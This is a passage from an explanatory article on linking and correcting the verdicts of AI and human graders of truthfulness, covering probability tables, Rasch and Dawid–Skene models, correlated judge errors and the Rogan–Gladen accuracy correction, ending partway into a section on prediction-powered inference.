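| Claude's verdict | Gemini's verdicts, pattern A | Gemini's verdicts, pattern B |
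|---|---|---|
| False (17) | 16 / 1 / 0 / 0 | 17 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Misleading (19) | 19 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 3 / 0 / 11 |
| Mostly True (26) | 5 / 2 / 1 / 18 | 10 / 0 / 3 / 13 |
| True (38) | 0 / 0 / 2 / 36 | 8 / 0 / 0 / 30 |

In pattern A, Gemini gives "False" to all 19 claims that Claude calls "Misleading", as the equipercentile link suggests. In pattern B, Gemini gives "False" to only five of those claims and "True" to 11. If the link were rounded to one label, it would convert 89% of individual verdicts correctly in pattern A and 65% in pattern B. Lenz has published the claim-by-claim verdicts, so a researcher could fill in the table with the actual counts.

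### A table of verdict probabilities

Dividing each row by its total gives the probability of each Gemini verdict for a given Claude verdict. In pattern B, when Claude calls a claim "Misleading", Gemini has a 5 in 19 chance (26%) of calling it "False" and an 11 in 19 chance (58%) of calling it "True".

To estimate Gemini's totals for a new batch, the evaluator multiplies the share of each Claude verdict by the probabilities in its row and adds up the results. Suppose Claude labels a new batch 50% "True", 30% "Mostly True", 10% "Misleading" and 10% "False". The estimated share of "True" verdicts from Gemini is:

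- pattern A: 50% × 36/38 + 30% × 18/26 = 68%
- pattern B: 50% × 30/38 + 30% × 13/26 + 10% × 11/19 = 60%

A probability table is more informative than a fixed crosswalk because it keeps the uncertainty about each verdict. It also works for unordered labels such as "outdated" and "unverifiable", which the other two methods can't handle. But each table converts verdicts in only one direction. Converting Gemini's verdicts into Claude's requires a second table, made by dividing each original count by its column total.

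### When are linked verdicts interchangeable?

Moses lists six requirements for treating scores from two tests as interchangeable, which Holland and Dorans (2006), in *Linking and Equating*, had brought together from earlier work. Applied to graders, they are:

- **Same construct:** both graders judge the same thing, such as factual accuracy.
- **Same conditions:** they have the same instructions and access to the same evidence.
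- **Equal and high reliability:** their verdicts are equally consistent, and neither grader's are very noisy.
- **Equity:** for an answer of any given quality, it makes no difference which grader judges it.
- **Symmetry:** converting from A to B and back returns the original score.
- **Same result in every subgroup:** the link is the same for each topic, AI model and type of answer.

The US National Academies use the word "equating" only for linking versions of a single test that are built to the same specifications. Linking the scales of two graders with different rubrics would rarely meet that definition.

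*Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a critical comment on an earlier list of five requirements, describes equal reliability as more of a convenience than a requirement. For truthfulness grades, though, unequal reliability can cause large errors in the link. Suppose grader A judges 90% of answers correctly and grader B 70%, whether the answers are true or false. On a batch in which half the answers are true, each passes 50%, so matching their pass rates treats a pass from A as equivalent to a pass from B. On a new batch in which 90% are true, A passes 82% and B only 66%. The link would overestimate B's pass rate by 16 points even though neither grader's standards have changed.

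When the requirements aren't met, an evaluator can still produce a concordance, which matches scores that had the same rank in the group studied. The best-known example links the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. In one version, maths made up half of the SAT score but a quarter of the ACT score, and the concordance differed between men and women and between ethnic groups.

Two truthfulness rubrics can differ in the same way. In the EBU and BBC study, Gemini had the highest rate of significant issues overall but the lowest rate of significant issues with general accuracy. Linking those two measures using only the other three assistants would therefore make Gemini's accuracy look much worse than it was.

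A concordance also says little about single answers when the two graders' scores are only weakly correlated. For a correlation of *r*, a linear link reduces the typical error in predicting B's score by the following proportion, compared with guessing B's average every time:

reduction = 1 − √(2(1 − *r*))

The reduction in error is 50% when *r* is 0.875, 11% when it is 0.6 and zero when it is 0.5. Below 0.5, the linked score is a worse guess than B's average. Moses cites Dorans's argument that evaluators should publish a concordance only if the correlation is at least 0.866, the point at which an ordinary linear prediction halves the error.

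Truthfulness ratings can fall far short of that. In the crowd-worker study by Roitero and colleagues, the correlations between scales were at most about 0.6 for statements by American politicians and 0.5 for statements by Australian politicians. Linear links between those scales would be little help in converting the rating of any single American statement, and useless or worse for the Australian ones.

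### Searching for cut points

If one grader scores answers from 0 to 100 and another uses labels, the evaluator has to choose cut points that divide the scores into labels. In equipercentile linking, the evaluator chooses them so that each label covers as many answers as the second grader gave it. In *On Transforming Relevance Scales*, Han, Roitero and colleagues (2019) instead searched for the cut points that produced the highest Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement. Their graders judged whether documents were relevant to a search query, not whether they were true.

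*Cheap IR Evaluation* (Roitero, 2020) shows how much the choice of cut point can matter. Two groups of experts had judged the same 805 documents, one on a four-level scale and the other as relevant or not relevant. Alpha between the groups was 0.595 when only the lowest level counted as "not relevant", 0.136 when the lowest two did, and −0.356 when the lowest three did. When crowd workers used the same four levels, agreement was highest with the lowest two counted as "not relevant". The best cut point therefore depended on who was grading as well as on the wording of the scale.

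There are three ways to reduce four levels to two, but the number grows quickly with more levels and labels. Cutting a 101-level scale into four labels means choosing three of the 100 gaps between neighbouring scores, which can be done in 161,700 ways. There are 75,287,520 ways to cut it into six.

With so many options, some cut points will fit the sample well by chance. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 sets of cut points, each with a true kappa of 0, and estimates each kappa with a standard error of 0.1. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.19 on average. Neighbouring cut points give similar results, so 75 million options amount to far fewer than 75 million independent attempts, but the highest estimate is still likely to be too high.

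There is a hint of this in Roitero's thesis, which compares rankings of search systems based on crowd workers' judgements with rankings based on expert judgements. When the 101-level scale was reduced to two labels using only the workers' agreement with one another, choosing a separate cut point for each of the 18 topics gave rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.72. Using a single cut point for all topics raised them to 0.75 to 0.77.

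Some methods chose cut points to match the expert judgements. With these methods, using separate cut points for each topic improved the correlation by at most 0.02 when reducing the scale to two labels, and by up to 0.05 when reducing the 101 levels to four. These gains may be overstated, because the same expert judgements were used to choose the cut points and to test them. Roitero recommends separate cut points because the best ones varied so much between topics, but each topic had only about 240 documents, so part of that variation may be noise. A single set of cut points is the safer default unless separate ones also work better on new answers.

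Searching for the best cut points can't create agreement that the ratings lack. Roitero and colleagues tried about 1% of the ways to cut their 101-level truthfulness ratings into six labels, and agreement among the workers (alpha) stayed between 0 and about 0.15.

### Choosing anchor items

Anchor items should resemble the answers whose grades the evaluator wants to convert. Exam boards try to match anchor questions to the full test in content and average difficulty, and the traditional minimum is 20 questions or 20% of the test. For truthfulness grades, the anchors should cover the same topics, answer lengths and AI models as the full batch, with a similar mix of correct, doubtful and wrong answers.

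Twenty anchors would be far too few to estimate how labels correspond. Gemini 3 Pro gave "Misleading" to 3% of claims, so a random sample of 20 would have a 54% chance of containing none of them. Getting about ten such claims would take around 330 randomly chosen anchors. Oversampling the rarer verdicts of the grader whose verdicts the table converts would require fewer. This doesn't bias the table's probabilities, because the evaluator calculates each row separately, but linear and equipercentile linking require weighting the anchors back to their normal shares.

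Exam boards disguise anchor questions so that test takers try as hard on them as on the other questions. For the same reason, graders shouldn't know which answers are anchors. The anchors should also appear at similar points in each grader's workload.

Graders also shouldn't be able to look up the verdicts. *Beyond Benchmarks* excluded Lenz's website from the models' searches where possible, but in ten of the 5,000 runs a model still cited Lenz's verdict on the claim it was judging. If graders can search the web, reusing published anchors could therefore make two graders look more alike than they are. Facts may also have changed since the earlier grading, so all graders need to judge each anchor as of the same date.

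### Testing a link on held-out answers

Before using a link, the evaluator should test it by holding out some of the shared answers, estimating the link on the rest and then converting A's verdicts on the held-out answers. All answers to the same question should go in the same group, or the test will be too easy. Any search for cut points must also exclude the held-out answers.

The right test of a link depends on how the evaluator will use it. If the goal is to compare accuracy rates, the test is whether the converted totals match B's actual totals. If the goal is to replace B's verdicts on single answers, the test is how often the converted verdict matches B's, compared with simpler methods. Claude's unconverted labels matched Gemini's on 53% of the Lenz claims, but guessing "True" every time would have matched on 54%. Having B grade some answers twice also helps, because a link can't be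 expected to match B's verdicts much more closely than B's own repeat verdicts do.

The evaluator should then estimate the link separately for each topic and AI model. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced measures of how much a link varies between subgroups. For a given score, the calculation is:

variation = √(weighted average of (subgroup's converted score − overall converted score)²) / standard deviation of B's scores

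Suppose a score of 4 out of 5 converts to 7 out of 10 overall, but to 6.5 for health answers and 7.5 for history answers. If the two subgroups are the same size and B's scores have a standard deviation of 2, the variation is 0.5 / 2, or 0.25. A reader who sees only this figure can miss the one-point gap between health and history, so Kolen and Brennan, who wrote a standard textbook on equating, also recommend comparing subgroups directly.

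A common rule in testing is that a difference matters if it is at least half the smallest step in the reported score, because rounding won't remove it. By that rule, each subgroup in this example is just far enough from the overall link to matter. But rounding can turn a much smaller difference into a different label, so the evaluator should count how many verdicts would change.

### New AI models and topics

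Moses warns that some of the most serious problems in linking arise when researchers estimate a link on one group and apply it to another. Applying an old link to a new AI model carries this risk because the new model's answers may contain a different mix of errors. For example, "mostly true" may have meant missing context in the older models' answers but small factual mistakes in the new model's. If grader B tolerates missing context but not mistakes, the old link will make the new model look too accurate.

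A probability table can also mispredict B's pass rate because more of the new model's answers are true. Suppose two graders each judge 90% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. If half the shared answers are true, B passes 82% of the answers that A passes and 18% of those that A fails. Now suppose 90% of a new model's answers are true, so each grader passes 82% of all its answers. The old table would predict that B passes only about 70% (82% × 82% + 18% × 18%).

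Matching the totals would give the right rate in this case, because the two graders are equally reliable. A probability table suits single verdicts on answers like those in the shared sample. Equipercentile linking can work better when accuracy changes, provided the graders measure the same thing equally reliably.

The safest approach is to have both graders judge a fresh sample of answers for every new AI model or major topic. The same applies when a company updates a model judge, because the new version is in effect a new grader. Errors build up when evaluators link each version only to the one before it. From 1994 to 2016, the makers of the SAT linked each new version of the test to four earlier ones, which made a faulty link easier to detect.

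The two Lenz studies share no claims or model set-ups, so their published verdicts can't be linked. Lenz could estimate a link by having one model grade the same new claims with both the May and the August prompts. This would measure how the change of prompt and scale affected that model. Lenz would have to repeat the test with the other models to find out whether the change affected them in the same way.

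## Can a grader's severity be separated from the truthfulness of the answers?

A pass rate of 60% can come from good answers and a strict grader, or from worse answers and a lenient one. The many-facet Rasch model, which education researchers use to study essay marking, estimates a level for every output and a severity for every grader at the same time, using the values that best fit all the verdicts together. Linking converts one grader's scale into another's, but the Rasch model can place dozens of graders on one scale.

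The model describes the choice between a verdict and the next lower one:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = level of the output − difficulty of the item − severity of the grader − threshold for verdict *k*

*P*ₖ is the probability that the grader gives verdict *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the verdict just below it. For truthfulness grades, the four terms mean:

- **Level:** how truthful the output is.
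- **Difficulty:** how hard it is to get a high verdict on one criterion of the rubric, such as sourcing. With a single criterion, this can be set to zero.
- **Severity:** how strict the grader is.
- **Threshold:** how high the bar is for this verdict compared with the one below it.

All four have the same unit, the logit, which is one point of log-odds.

With two verdicts, one criterion and a threshold of zero, the probability of passing depends only on the answer's level and the grader's severity. An answer at level 1 has log-odds of 1 under a grader of severity 0, so it passes with probability 0.73. Under a grader of severity 1, the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 0.50. If two AI models gave only answers at level 1 and each grader judged one model, the models' expected accuracy figures would be 73% and 50%, even though their answers were equally true.

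The same answer might get these verdicts on a three-label scale with thresholds of −1 for "half true" and 1 for "true":

| Grader's severity | "False" | "Half true" | "True" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% |

In the May study by Lenz, Gemini 3 Pro was stricter than Claude Opus 4.7 at one cut point and more lenient at another. A single severity value can't describe this pattern, so some versions of the statistical model give each grader separate thresholds. These thresholds also capture centrality, the tendency to avoid both ends of the scale.

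### Comparing graders through shared answers

Suppose graders A and B pass or fail the same 100 answers. A passes 30 that B fails, and B passes 10 that A fails. Under the Rasch model, the expected ratio of these two counts depends only on the graders' severities, because the truthfulness of each answer cancels out. The estimated difference in severity is the natural logarithm of 30/10, so B is about 1.1 logits more severe than A. This kind of separation is one reason the Rasch model has a special status among measurement models, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Models*.

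Graders A and C can be compared through B even if they never judged the same answer. If B and C both graded another batch, and C was 0.4 logits more lenient than B there, then C is about 0.7 logits more severe than A, assuming B was equally strict in both batches. Each added comparison increases the uncertainty. The comparison of A and B has a standard error of about 0.37 logits, so if the comparison of B and C is equally precise, the one between A and C has a standard error of about 0.52.

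If two groups of verdicts aren't linked by shared graders or answers, the data can't separate differences in severity from differences in truthfulness between the groups. Suppose A and B judge only model X's answers, and C and D judge only model Y's. Adding one logit to both the truthfulness of all Y's answers and the severity of C and D leaves every predicted probability unchanged. If Y gets better grades, its answers may be more truthful or its graders more lenient, and more verdicts of the same kind won't settle which. Software may still produce a ranking by assuming, for example, that both pairs of graders are equally severe on average.

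*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) suggests three to five graders per output, but warns that this isn't enough if separate groups of graders never grade the same outputs. The EBU and BBC study could have this problem. Unless some answers went to journalists from more than one broadcaster, the Rasch model couldn't show whether DW found more problems because its journalists were stricter or because the answers they graded were worse.

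### Anchors, misfit and disordered thresholds

The scale has no natural zero, so the evaluator has to choose one. To anchor the scale to human graders, the evaluator estimates the levels and difficulties from human verdicts, then holds them fixed while estimating the severities and thresholds of new graders. A model judge's severity then shows how much harsher or more lenient it is than the human graders, not just how it compares with other model judges.

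Misfit statistics check whether a grader behaves as the model predicts. For each verdict, the evaluator subtracts the expected value, divides by the expected standard deviation and squares the result. These squares should average about 1. For example, a grader of severity 0 should pass 95% of answers at level 3. Each pass gives a square of 0.05 and each fail gives about 20, so if the grader fails 10% of these answers instead of 5%, the average rises to about 2.

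That would be outside the conventional range of 0.5 to 1.5, which Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used to flag graders in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*. High values mean verdicts are more erratic than expected, while low values mean they are too predictable, perhaps because a grader gives the same score on every criterion.

Thresholds should rise from each verdict to the next. If they don't, they are disordered, and at least one label is never the most likely verdict. With thresholds of −1 and 1, an answer at level 0 gets "half true" 58% of the time from a grader of severity 0. If the thresholds are swapped, that falls to 16%, which is the highest chance at any level. The usual remedy is to merge the label with a neighbour. Gemini 3 Pro, which gave "Misleading" and "Mostly True" to only 3% of claims each in the May study, might well have disordered thresholds.

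### Nine model judges on a human scale for hate speech

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, August 2026) applied these checks to nine AI models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated hate speech in social media comments, not truthfulness. The comments came from a collection that more than 11,000 people had rated on ten items, ranging from sentiment and respect to calls for violence and genocide. Earlier researchers had used the Rasch model to build a scale from those ratings.

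Sachdeva and Boudol first built a separate scale from the AI models' ratings alone. This scale ranked 5,990 comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. They then anchored the models to the human scale using 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings.

Severity here means reluctance to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person, but they differed a lot from one another. GPT-5.4 had a severity of −0.18 and Llama 3.3 70B had −1.27, so Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring responses were about three times GPT-5.4's.

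The thresholds for three five-level items (dehumanisation, violence and genocide) were badly disordered, yet the models agreed fairly well on violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76. This can happen if most comments are either clearly violent or clearly not, because the models then agree on the extremes and rarely use the labels in between. A five-label truthfulness scale could likewise have disordered thresholds despite a high alpha.

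Severity also depended on the item being rated. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and item, and 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. All the models flagged hate speech more readily on the overall question than their general severity predicted, and they were generally more reluctant to flag it on the three most extreme items. Reversing the order of the questions nearly halved gpt-oss-120B's odds of choosing a more hateful response.

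### Summaries, essays and clinical answers

In October 2026, Cong and colleagues studied a task closer to truthfulness. Seventeen small open-weight models rated 1,600 news summaries from SummEval on four criteria, one of which was consistency with the source article. The researchers compared these ratings with those from three experts and five crowd workers.

After adjustment for severity, the correlation between the models' and people's estimates of summary quality was only 0.37. The low figure is partly due to the choice of graders, since the rank correlation was 0.69 with only the experts and the seven larger models.

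Cong and colleagues then measured how far each summary's ratings were from the values the Rasch model predicted. They called a case hard if this gap was above the median for that group of graders. For consistency with the source, 75% of cases were hard for the models and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. So the severity adjustment explained the models' ratings least well on the criterion closest to factual accuracy. The researchers also forced the thresholds into order, so their results can't show whether any were disordered.

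Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses before collecting any data and found that 12 model judges differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on Portuguese essays. On four sets of English essays, the judges' spread was 15% to 33% of the score range, while pairs of trained people differed by about 1%. In another essay study, *Judging the Judges*, an AI model matched a human expert's overall severity, so large gaps aren't inevitable.

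Severity changed in all five of Sunkavalli's comparisons between model versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. An evaluator who applied an old version's severity estimate to a new one would mistake these shifts for changes in the essays. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would have detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

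The audit also looked for halo, the tendency for a general impression to influence separate scores. The planned comparison suggested that the judges showed at least as much halo as trained people, but it used different essays and criteria for the two groups. When Sunkavalli compared the two groups on the same essays and criteria, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. Asking for each score in a separate prompt roughly halved the halo, so separate prompts are useful for anyone who wants separate verdicts on accuracy and completeness.

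A single severity value for each judge was also too simple. On two of the four English essay sets, the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, relative to human scores. On another set, they were harsher on weak essays. When Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored Portuguese essays to estimate each judge's average offset and subtracted it, the typical error fell only from 191 to 160 points. Most of the remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays, which no severity adjustment can remove.

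The Rasch model fitted these scores poorly, and Sunkavalli treats it as a description rather than a tested theory. Every judge had scored every Portuguese essay, so simple averages could confirm the order of the judges' severity. Evaluators most need the Rasch model when graders have judged different outputs, but then they can't use simple averages to check it.

Severity can also depend on the scoring protocol. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), four AI models graded clinical answers out of 100 under two protocols. Changing the protocol shifted their average scores by 22 to 46 points. A severity estimate therefore applies to a grader using a particular protocol.

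### Correcting human ratings

No published study appears to have applied the many-facet Rasch model to factual accuracy alone. In the closest study, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed 6,312 ratings that 15 people gave to news summaries. Factual accuracy was one of four criteria, and it referred to whether a summary matched its article rather than whether it was true. The summaries came from 17 AI systems, human writers and a method that copied each article's first three sentences.

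Three of the raters tended to be severe and three lenient, and one of the severe raters also favoured the middle of the scale. A system called T5 had the highest raw average among the AI systems, but after the correction, two systems trained on human feedback scored higher than all the other AI systems and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores had misrepresented the systems, partly because lenient raters had graded some of them.

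That explanation is doubtful. Most raters judged all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so nearly the same mix of strict and lenient raters judged each source of summaries. Differences in severity should have had little effect on the ranking.

The statistical method may be responsible instead. The researchers fitted a separate Rasch model to each source of summaries because they could not estimate a combined model with a term for the source. Each fit has its own zero, so a level of 1 may not mean the same thing in all of them. The study, which the researchers describe as a proof of concept, shows how to find unusual raters, but its support for the new ranking is much weaker.

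### Is truthfulness one dimension?

The Rasch model places every output on a single line from less to more truthful. But one answer may give a wrong date and another may omit important context, and two graders may reasonably disagree about which is worse. Soprano and colleagues found that most crowd workers used several labels when rating one statement on multiple dimensions of truthfulness. They took this as further evidence that the dimensions are distinct, although careless rating would produce the same pattern.

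Defenders of the Rasch model reply that misfit statistics will reveal the problem. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that researchers in this tradition treat a poor fit as information about the graders, the items or the thing being measured, not as a reason to make the model more flexible.

A grader's overall misfit statistic can completely miss that graders are strict about different faults. Suppose 50 answers contain a wrong date and another 50 lack context. Grader A passes 80% of the first kind and 40% of the second, and grader B does the opposite. Both pass 60% overall, so they get the same severity. If the statistical model puts all the answers at the same level, it predicts a 60% pass rate for each kind, and the average misfit is exactly 1 for both graders. The conflict appears only if the evaluator calculates results separately for each kind of fault, or adds terms to the model for combinations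 of grader and fault, as Sachdeva and Boudol did for their items.

Checks across criteria are instead vulnerable to halo, in which raters who form a general impression of a summary give it similar scores on every criterion, even when it is better on some than on others. Halo could explain why Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that their four criteria behaved approximately like one dimension.

For truthfulness, it is therefore safer to fit accuracy, completeness and sourcing separately, at least until the data show that they can share a scale. Labels such as "unverifiable" and "outdated" should stay out of the ranking because they don't mark a level between false and true.

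### The Dawid–Skene model

The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, doesn't need an ordered scale. It assumes that every output has one correct verdict and estimates an error table for each grader, showing how often the grader gives each verdict when each possible verdict is correct. It does this without reference verdicts:

1. Take the majority verdict on each output as a first guess.
2. Compare each grader's verdicts with the guesses to build an error table.
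3. Recalculate the probability of each correct verdict, giving more weight to graders whose tables look more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

The method works because accurate graders agree with others more often. Suppose three graders make independent errors and are equally accurate on true and false answers. A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If *a* is a grader's accuracy and *s* = 2*a* − 1, two graders' values of *s* multiply to twice their agreement rate minus 1. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so:

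*s* for grader A = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

That makes A 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C, although nobody has checked a single answer.

Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit the agreement rates equally well, with every verdict reversed. Ba and colleagues choose whichever of the two solutions agrees better with the majority vote. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which applies a related model to repeated verdicts from one judge, instead assumes that the judge accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Even a very lenient judge can meet this condition. One judge accepted about 88% of correct answers and 79% of incorrect ones, so a majority vote over its repeated verdicts would usually accept the incorrect answers too.

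| | Many-facet Rasch | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|
| Each output has | a level on a continuous scale | one correct verdict |
| Each grader has | a severity | an error table |
| Labels | must be ordered | may be unordered |
| Main simplification | a grader is equally severe on all outputs | outputs with the same correct verdict are equally hard |

*Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) combines the two approaches for pass-or-fail verdicts by giving each grader a sensitivity and specificity and each item a difficulty. Models with more parameters need more data. With four labels, even a Dawid–Skene table has 12 numbers to estimate, and the ones for rare labels may have to be estimated from very few outputs.

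### Errors that graders share

Both models treat the graders' shared judgment as the truth. If nine graders believe that vitamin C cures a cold overnight and the tenth, a doctor, doesn't, an answer making that claim will get a high level from the Rasch model and a verdict of "true" from Dawid–Skene. The doctor's correct verdict will count as misfit, severity or error.

Suppose the three graders above all give the same wrong verdict on 10% of answers and behave as before on the rest. Their agreement rates rise to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%, and the same calculation now overestimates every grader's accuracy.

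| Grader | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 90% |
| B | 72% | 83% |
| C | 63% | 74% |

Shared errors on this scale are realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine AI models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and compared their answers with the majority verdict of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Some of these items may have been ambiguous, but the models' errors were still strongly correlated on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

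Dawid–Skene was less accurate on this task than a simple majority vote (70.7% compared with 72.0%). On three other datasets, it was within a percentage point of the majority vote. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. A panel of nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

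Stronger judges may share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Although the judges came from different companies, the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

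Newer methods try to account for errors that judges share. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between judges, and *JABER* (2026) allows for the possibility that agreement reflects a shared bias. Such methods can give less weight to a group of judges that tend to err together, as long as a grader outside the group disagrees. The gains are uncertain in practice. Hossain and colleagues tested two filters designed for shared errors on eight factuality datasets, and neither beat a simple majority vote.

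A low correlation doesn't prove that judges are independent. When Hossain and colleagues altered reference labels to imitate a group of judges failing together, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, even though the majority became less reliable.

If all the graders make the same mistake, no statistical model can detect it from their verdicts alone. Anchoring grades to human judgments helps only where those judgments are right, and in DeepFact, experts working alone misjudged 39% of the hidden tests. Finding a shared mistake requires evidence from outside the panel, such as planted errors or carefully checked reference verdicts.

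## How is a reported accuracy rate corrected for the grader's errors?

An evaluator can estimate a model's true accuracy from its reported accuracy by using two rates: how often the grader passes correct answers and how often it fails incorrect ones. The evaluator measures both rates on a calibration set, a sample of answers with both a reference verdict and a grader's verdict. The method corrects only the overall accuracy rate and doesn't show which individual verdicts were wrong.

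### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A grader's passes include correct answers that it rightly passed and incorrect answers that it wrongly passed. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers it passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers it fails, so:

reported pass rate = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true accuracy = (reported pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

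Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges.

Suppose graders A and B judge the same answers and report different accuracy rates.

| Grader | Reported | Sensitivity | Specificity | Calculation | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
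| A | 72% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 / 0.60 | 70% |
| B | 64% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.49 / 0.70 | 70% |

The graders' errors account for the whole eight-point gap. Grader A passes 30% of incorrect answers, and these slightly outnumber the correct answers it rejects, so its figure is slightly too high. Grader B makes both kinds of error at the same rate, but there are more correct answers than incorrect ones for it to misjudge, so its figure is too low.

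Whether a grader's figure is too high or too low depends on the model's true accuracy. The two kinds of error cancel out when true accuracy is 75% for grader A and 50% for grader B. Below that point the reported figure is too high, and above it too low. Imperfect graders therefore make models look more alike than they are. If one model is 90% accurate and another is 50% accurate, grader A reports 84% and 60%, which shrinks the gap from 40 points to 24.

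### How certain is the corrected rate?

The usual margin of error for a pass rate only reflects the number of answers graded. A corrected rate is also uncertain because the evaluator has estimated sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues combine the three sources of uncertainty. Slightly simplified, their formula is:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

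Here *p* is the reported rate on *n* answers and *θ* is the corrected rate. The evaluator estimated specificity, *q*₀, from *m*₀ incorrect answers and sensitivity, *q*₁, from *m*₁ correct ones.

Suppose grader A judged 1,000 answers, and the calibration set has another 140 correct and 60 incorrect answers. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate is 61% to 79%. Treating sensitivity and specificity as known exactly would give an interval of 65% to 75%, which is much too narrow.

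In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true accuracy unless the judge's errors canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, which is the intended rate.

In one of Lee and colleagues' settings, a judge with grader A's error rates reports an accuracy of 30%. They estimate that an interval narrower than ten percentage points then requires about 200 calibration examples. This setting is unusually favourable because the judge would report 30% even if every answer were wrong, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the interval stops there instead of extending below it. Even so, their full formula gives closer to 360 examples, split evenly between correct and incorrect answers. For grader A's reported rate of 72%, it gives about 540.

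Splitting the calibration labels unevenly between correct and incorrect answers can reduce the number needed. When the corrected accuracy is near zero, almost all the calibration uncertainty comes from specificity, so the evaluator should mostly label incorrect answers. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then using the error rates from those labels to decide how to split the rest. For grader A's 72%, their rule would split 200 labels into about 120 correct and 80 incorrect answers, which barely improves on an even split.

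If the 200 calibration answers are a random sample of the model's answers, the evaluator could ignore grader A and report the share of those 200 that people passed. That figure would have a margin of error of 6.4 points, compared with 9.4 for the corrected rate, so using grader A's 1,000 extra verdicts makes the estimate less precise.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected accuracy rate is more precise than a rate estimated from human verdicts alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.854, even if the judge can grade unlimited answers at no cost. Grader B, at 0.85, falls just short of this threshold. None of the seven judges they tested met the requirement on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, another test of preferences. Judges' sensitivity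 and specificity could be higher or lower when they grade factual accuracy.

### More than two verdicts

When a scale has more than two verdicts, the evaluator replaces sensitivity and specificity with a table of error rates like those in the Dawid–Skene model. For this correction, the evaluator estimates the table from reference verdicts.

| Correct verdict | Grader says "true" | Grader says "half true" | Grader says "false" |
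|---|---|---|---|
| True | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Half true | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| False | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Suppose this grader labels 44% of answers "true", 28% "half true" and 28% "false". If *t*, *h* and *f* are the correct shares, then:

- 0.8*t* + 0.2*h* = 0.44
- 0.2*t* + 0.6*h* + 0.2*f* = 0.28
- 0.2*h* + 0.8*f* = 0.28

The solution is 50% true, 20% half true and 30% false, so the grader overused the middle label. In matrix terms, the evaluator multiplies the reported shares by the inverse of the table of error rates. This fails if the table's rows are too similar, for example if the grader treats "half true" and "false" answers identically.

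Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided the ends of a six-label scale borrowed from conference reviews. Of 1,000 items, 250 should have received "weak accept". The judge gave that label to about 312 on average, and the correction, based on 200 calibration items, reduced the estimate to about 265. For the rare label "strong accept", which 50 items should have received, the corrected estimate was no more accurate than the raw count. The judge gave that label to 43 items on average, and the corrected estimate averaged 57.

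Six labels require 30 error rates, so Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare labels or assuming that the judge confuses only neighbouring ones. That assumption is risky for truthfulness scales, because graders sometimes disagree by several steps.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the human verdicts and uses the judge to refine them. The improved version, PPI++, works as follows:

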